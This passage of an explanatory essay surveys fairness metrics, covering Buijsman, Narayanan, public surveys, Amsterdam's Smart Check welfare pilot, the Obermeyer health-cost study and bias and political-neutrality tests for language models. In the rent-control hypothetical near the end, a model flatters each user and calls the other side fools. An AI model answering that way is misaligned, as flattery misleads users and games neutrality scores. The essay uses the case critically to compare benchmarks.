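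Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, follows the tree for a bank that wants to improve access to credit. If the bank says it has a policy of helping disadvantaged groups and wants proportional representation, the tree leads to statistical parity. If it says it has no such policy and worries most about false positives (loans to people who can't repay them), the tree leads to equal false positive rates.

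Facts can show that a choice of metric was a mistake. Buijsman cites simulations by Liu and colleagues in which statistical parity led banks to make more unaffordable loans to the disadvantaged group, sometimes leaving it worse off than before. A bank that chose parity to help that group would have a good reason to change its mind, but only because it cares about its borrowers' welfare.

Buijsman thinks the tree needs a moral theory behind it and turns to the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls's difference principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the worst-off. Buijsman infers that designers should focus on whichever mistake most affects the welfare of the worst-off. For loans this is the false positive, since a default can leave a borrower worse off than a refusal. For a program that diagnoses lung cancer it is probably the false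 negative, because doctors can check a false alarm before starting chemotherapy, but a missed cancer keeps growing. He therefore recommends equal false negative rates for the cancer program.

Deciding which of Rawls's principles applies is a value judgement. Rawls also requires fair equality of opportunity, which takes priority over the difference principle. Buijsman accepts that health could fall under it, because sick people can't compete for jobs on equal terms. For such goods he prefers statistical parity, perhaps with allowance for legitimate differences. The same theory can therefore support equal false negative rates or statistical parity for the same cancer program, depending on whether health is one benefit among others or a precondition of opportunity, which medical data can't settle.

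Identifying the worst-off takes another judgement. They could be the sickest patients or the poorest people in society, and Buijsman chooses the poorest. The difference principle concerns how well off the worst-off are, which equal error rates may or may not improve.

Buijsman illustrates the uncertainty with a study of mortgage applications by Zou and Khern-am nuai. A program adjusted for fairness approved 12,494 black applicants instead of 4,722, but the average loan to them fell by 36%, and the overall false positive rate rose by 362%. He doesn't know how many of the new borrowers defaulted, so he can't say whether black applicants gained.

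Optimisation methods leave a similar choice. They can find every option where fairness, by a given measure, cannot be increased without reducing accuracy, and rule out options that are worse on both counts. Someone still has to choose the measure beforehand and one of the remaining options afterwards. Narayanan's claim that mathematics cannot rank the criteria holds up, provided we accept that mathematics can eliminate bad options and that evidence can change people's minds.

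### Why predict at all?

People debating metrics can take for granted that an institution should be making predictions at all. Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017) raised this objection in *Interventions over Predictions*, at the same 2018 conference as Narayanan's tutorial. They argued that the central ethical question about risk assessment is its purpose, more than its bias or accuracy.

They point out that in the 1920s, American courts used these tools to choose a treatment for offenders, whom clinicians assessed, rather than to forecast. In the 1970s, as faith in rehabilitation collapsed, statistical tools based mainly on fixed facts such as age and criminal record took over. A judge can use a score of that kind to decide whom to hold, but not to learn what would make the person less dangerous. Later tools added things a court could help to change, including unemployment and drug use,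 but still relied on correlations.

Barabas and colleagues want researchers to look for causes of crime and test ways to reduce it. They apply this even to pretrial release, which looks like a pure forecasting task. They cite evidence that high bail, which often keeps people in jail, increases later reoffending, so detaining someone because of a predicted risk may increase that risk.

The objection is right that no fairness metric can settle whether a county should score defendants at all. But a tool with a different purpose still requires a choice of metric. Counselling and housing are scarce, so a tool that assigns them also needs a rule for who comes first. Its false positives would help people instead of harming them. The encyclopedia notes that a higher false positive rate for black people seems unfair when the result is prison, but not when it is a useful service.

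### Narayanan's second thoughts

By 2022 Narayanan had moved some way towards this objection. In his James Baldwin lecture at Princeton that October, *The limits of the quantitative approach to discrimination*, Narayanan (2022) recalled that computer scientists had spent years looking for one definition of fairness and had failed. He concluded, as he had in the tutorial, that quantitative methods "cannot possibly resolve debates that arise from conflict between values". He added that people should be especially suspicious of methods that promise to replace democratic debate.

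Narayanan had become much more critical of the metrics themselves. In 2018 he had celebrated the growing number of definitions, but now he said each captured only a small part of what people mean by fairness, and that equalising false positive rates in tools like COMPAS "doesn't solve the problem". He thought it profoundly unjust to take away someone's freedom because of a prediction, especially one only slightly better than chance.

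He also argued that data from a single moment miss discrimination that builds up over time. Black people make up about 7% of the workforce at Fortune 500 companies but only 1% of chief executives. His simple model assumed that reaching the top takes 20 years of quarterly performance reviews. A 2.5% bias in each review would compound over those 80 reviews to a sevenfold gap. By his rough estimate, detecting a bias that small would take tens of thousands of reviews. The model shows how a metric applied to one decision could reveal almost no bias, though it doesn't show that the actual gap arose this way.

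He also warned of what he called performativity, in which policymakers come to treat what researchers measure as the definition of discrimination. His example was hiring software marketed as able to judge applicants from short videos. In one experiment, a bookshelf in the background substantially changed an applicant's score. Narayanan called such products "elaborate random number generators". In his experience, regulators mainly asked whether the software selected black applicants less often than white ones. Vendors can fix a gap in selection rates fairly easily, because random selection favours no group. The software can then pass the regulators' test while still rejecting good candidates for no reason.

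Under the "four-fifths rule", a hiring test is suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* criticises computer scientists for using the rule to measure compliance with discrimination law, when it is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination.

Narayanan traced his disillusionment largely to his work on the fairness textbook, where he said many of the same points appear "in a more muted form". He acknowledged that part of his new position is itself a value judgement. Researchers normally presume there is no discrimination until someone proves it. He suggested that when they find a large disparity, they should presume discrimination and place the burden of proof on those who deny it. He also argued that inequality and discrimination can't be separated. Hedden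 does separate them, since he thinks a fair algorithm can operate in an unjust society. Yet both conclude that the best remedy may lie outside the algorithm.

Narayanan told the audience that quantitative methods, as researchers currently use them to study discrimination, do more harm than good. He still uses them because, he said, policymakers take numbers more seriously than other evidence, and if critical researchers withdrew, companies and less careful researchers would supply the numbers. He also thought that almost none of the faults he described were inherent in quantitative work.

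He recommended spending more time building good datasets and simply describing what they contain. His own team had failed to prove that websites discriminated against users, but it had collected evidence of hidden tracking. Publishing that evidence helped persuade companies such as Apple to restrict tracking. He also praised a study of people in New York who missed court dates for minor offences. Many had found the summons form confusing, and a clearer form and text-message reminders greatly reduced the number who failed to appear.

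## What happens when a measure has to be chosen: surveys, a welfare system and language models

An institution that scores people has to choose a fairness measure, even though philosophers disagree about which is right. If the choice depends on values, an obvious step is to ask the public, and researchers began doing so around the time of Narayanan's tutorial.

### Asking the public

In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2019) asked 200 Americans how a loan officer should divide $50,000 between two applicants who differed only in how reliably they repaid loans. Each participant saw one pair of repayment rates, ranging from 55% and 50% to 100% and 20%. They rated the fairness of splitting the money equally, giving it all to the applicant with the higher rate, and splitting it in proportion to the rates. With rates of 70% and 40%, the proportional split gives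 the applicants about $31,800 and $18,200.

Participants rated the proportional split fairer than the equal one for every pair of rates. They also preferred it to giving everything to the better applicant, except when the rates were very far apart. The researchers took this as support for a definition called "calibrated fairness", which requires rewards in proportion to merit and is unrelated to calibration within groups.

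They then told another 1,800 people the applicants' race. The proportional split remained the favourite overall, but race affected how people ranked the other two decisions. When the repayment rates were far apart, participants thought it fairer to give all the money to the applicant with the higher rate than to split it equally, but only if that applicant was black. Participants evidently thought race mattered even when they knew the repayment rates, although all three definitions in the study treat it as irrelevant once those rates are known.

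Money is easy to divide, but a judge must either release a defendant or not. The study also left out predictive parity and error rate balance, so its results don't show which side the public would take in the COMPAS dispute.

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *EARN Fairness*, put the metrics themselves to 18 people with no AI training. An interactive tool explained eight metrics using a model that rated people's credit as good or bad. Participants ranked their three favourites alone, then met in teams to agree on a choice. Nobody ranked statistical parity first, although it is the metric researchers use most. The most popular first choices were these:

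- **Conditional statistical parity** (7 people): the model approves the same share of each group among people who are alike in relevant ways, such as having similar jobs or savings.
- **Counterfactual fairness** (6 people): the model would give a person the same result if they belonged to a different group.
- **Consistency** (5 people): the model gives similar people the same result.

One team voted, another insisted on unanimity and got stuck, and two members dominated the debate in the third. All three still ended by combining conditional statistical parity with counterfactual fairness, but they disagreed about which should come first. One team treated the second metric as a kind of appeal when somebody complained. The teams agreed on definitions but did not have to show that a bank could build a useful model that met them.

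People move further from the standard list when they have more freedom. In *I think this is fair* (2025), participants chose counterfactual fairness 31 times and a metric of their own 28 times. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) helped 18 people turn their own ideas of fairness into 47 testable criteria. Only 15 were existing metrics used unchanged. Another 18 concerned how the model reached its decisions, and most of those barred it from using certain facts, such as gender or whether the applicant had a telephone. This is blindness again, which does little to stop a program from using proxies for those facts.

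Two other studies from 2026 suggest that people don't value equality between groups for its own sake. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people, most with technical backgrounds, about a program that detects cancer in two races. When participants didn't know how accurate a separate model for each race would be, they preferred equal accuracy. When they learned that a model built for one race was 10 points more accurate than a model built for the other, they tended to rate a combined system fairer if it kept the gap. They tended to prefer this even to a system that raised accuracy for both races to the higher figure, though that result was statistically weaker. No one seems to gain from the less accurate system, and Tong and colleagues suspect that participants anchored on the first numbers they saw.

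The largest of the new studies, *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026), tested fairness against other goals by giving 777 Americans scenarios about prison sentences, mortgages, health insurance and hiring. Between 68% and 80% of those who had to trade bias against accuracy favoured accuracy. But the bias was favouritism towards brunettes, which has no history comparable to racial bias, and the least biased option came with "highly incorrect" results. Some participants reasoned that favouring a small group did little harm to everyone else, and others said that wrong results were themselves unfair.

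A survey can show that experts' usual metric has little support among the people it is meant to protect, and it can reveal reasons the experts missed. But the answers depend on the example and the options offered, and a majority can prefer an unjust rule. People answering a questionnaire also do not have to live with the results, as welfare applicants in Amsterdam did.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

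Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. In more than half of these investigations, they find no wrongdoing. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes a city trying hard not to repeat earlier Dutch scandals. In the worst, the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud.

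The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, leaving out gender, nationality and age. The technical account, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, gives figures for the original version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 35% | 53% |
| False positive rate | 26% | 44% |
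| False positive share | 14% | 18% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 67% |

The pattern is like that of COMPAS. The model flagged innocent non-Dutch applicants far more often than innocent Dutch ones, yet its flags were more often correct for non-Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the false positive share, which is the proportion of everyone in a group who is wrongly flagged. Officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly and thought predictive parity focused too narrowly on efficiency.

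This measure is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, which counts only innocent people in the denominator. The figures above imply that 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants warranted investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of each group, an innocent Dutch applicant would have had a 26% chance of being flagged, compared with 34% for an innocent non-Dutch applicant. The two measures are nearly equal when few people in either group have made a serious error.

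When the city tested the model on past applications, non-Dutch citizens were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with Western ones. The city also checked its human caseworkers for bias, which few institutions do, and found that they had the opposite bias, against women and Dutch nationals.

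To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants who had warranted investigation, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less. Among those who had not, they did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between wrongdoing and facts correlated with nationality. The gap in false positives between Western and non-Western applicants nearly vanished.

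But the difference in predictive value between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened, and so did the difference in false positives between parents and people without children. Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed, which overstates the theorems. They rule out equality on every measure at once, but they don't imply that narrowing one gap always widens another.

Before the live pilot, the city claimed on its *Researchworthiness* page in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register that the model was more accurate than staff and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The pilot, in the summer of 2023, covered nearly 1,600 applications and supported neither claim. The model flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding the right ones. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men,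 and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

Lighthouse thinks the cutoff was too low, which would explain the extra investigations but not the reversal in bias. Splitting 1,600 applications by gender or nationality and counting only the mistakes leaves fairly small numbers, so chance may have played a part.

The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, had objected long before this. It first saw the plan in late 2021, and its criticisms led the city to drop some variables, including age. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that it affected fundamental rights and was "disproportionate" when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council did not want the city to score applicants at all, so a better metric would not have resolved its objection.

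Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also argued that correcting the bias by nationality would not protect migrant women, and that correcting the bias against migrant women would not protect those in particular neighbourhoods.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with such bias. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. Applications went back to the caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured but not corrected, so the city in effect accepted one set of disparities because it already existed. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told Pulitzer Center reporters that stopping was "a bit like no decision".

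### What the system predicts

Smart Check was trained to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted staff had applied subjectively. Every measure in the table except the share flagged depends on that label, just as ProPublica's error rates depended on rearrest. Choosing the target a model is trained to predict is therefore as much a value judgement as choosing a metric.

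The best-known example is an algorithm used in American health care to select patients for extra help with complex conditions, which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. It predicted how much each patient would cost, as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black and white patients with the same score later cost about the same, so an auditor checking calibration against cost would have found little wrong.

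But at the score that enrolled people automatically, black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The health system spent less on black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because black patients had less access to care, and the program treated lower spending as a sign of better health. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

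Predicting cost is reasonable for an insurer planning a budget, but wrong for a hospital trying to find the sickest patients. De Zwart made a similar point when he asked why Amsterdam didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied for it.

### Language models

A chatbot is harder to test than either system. COMPAS gave each defendant a score, and the reporters could check whether that person was later arrested. When somebody asks a language model to improve a cover letter, there may be no correct answer to compare with the result, and the model may not know which groups the user belongs to. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024), Anthis, Lum and colleagues reviewed the main technical definitions of fairness and argued that each either does not extend to general-purpose models or is infeasible in practice, partly because there are so many combinations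 of users, tasks and sensitive characteristics. A developer can still test a model for one purpose, such as ranking job applicants, but passing that test is little evidence that the model is fair in its other uses.

Even a clear test of bias may reward the wrong behaviour. Many tests change the group named in a question and check that the answer stays the same, but Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, point out that the answer should sometimes change. For example, American law on compulsory military service treats men and women differently, and a model that ignored this would be wrong. The researchers wrote 16,000 questions to test whether models draw distinctions where they should. They tested ten models and found that existing methods for reducing bias can make models worse at this. Some of the questions have factual answers, but others depend on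 values, such as whether an insult does more harm to one group than to another.

Both papers start from the fairness literature that Narayanan surveyed. Developers face a similar choice between measures when they test language models for political neutrality, although that dispute has a different origin. In October 2025 OpenAI published a test of about 500 questions, some neutral and some politically loaded, on 100 topics. Answers lose marks for faults such as dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, covering only one side, or presenting a political opinion as the model's own. The following month Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of requests for the same kind of help, made from opposing political positions. The main score depends on whether the two answers are equally thorough and helpful. Anthropic also measures how often the model acknowledges opposing views and how often it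 refuses to answer.

The US government's definition covers the developer's conduct as well as the model's answers. President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" requires the models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma, and that label is itself a contested political judgement. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts.

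Suppose one user asks a model to explain why rent control is a good idea, and another asks why it is a bad one. The model tells each user that they are right and that only a fool would disagree, then gives equally detailed arguments. The pair of answers would do well on Anthropic's main score because the model helped both sides equally, although it would do badly on acknowledging opposing views. On OpenAI's test, each answer would lose marks for inflaming the user's opinion. The federal order might permit both answers, since the users asked for one-sided arguments. Equal treatment can still produce poor results for everyone, as it does when hiring software picks people at random.

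### Who should choose

Amsterdam consulted the people its system would affect, but they had no power to stop it. Officials had worked on the system for years before Elisabeth IJmker, an elected member of the city council, learned of the pilot in the month it was due to start. She thought the city had followed many protocols without debating what bias was or when profiling was justified. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist who studies fairness, told the reporters that such systems work only "when people buy into them". IEAI (2025), an AI ethics institute in Munich that ran its own workshops with Amsterdam residents, calls participation a fundamental right.

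Some developers have tried something similar with language models. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the results. Other researchers would rather not settle on one set of values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) describes models that could present the range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular viewpoint on request, or reflect the spread of opinion in a population.

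Public deliberation works best where people already agree. Anthropic's exercise kept rules that had support across different groups of voters, so the most divisive proposals dropped out. When somebody asks about rent control, a language model can postpone the choice by presenting several viewpoints, but a welfare office has to decide whether to investigate an applicant.
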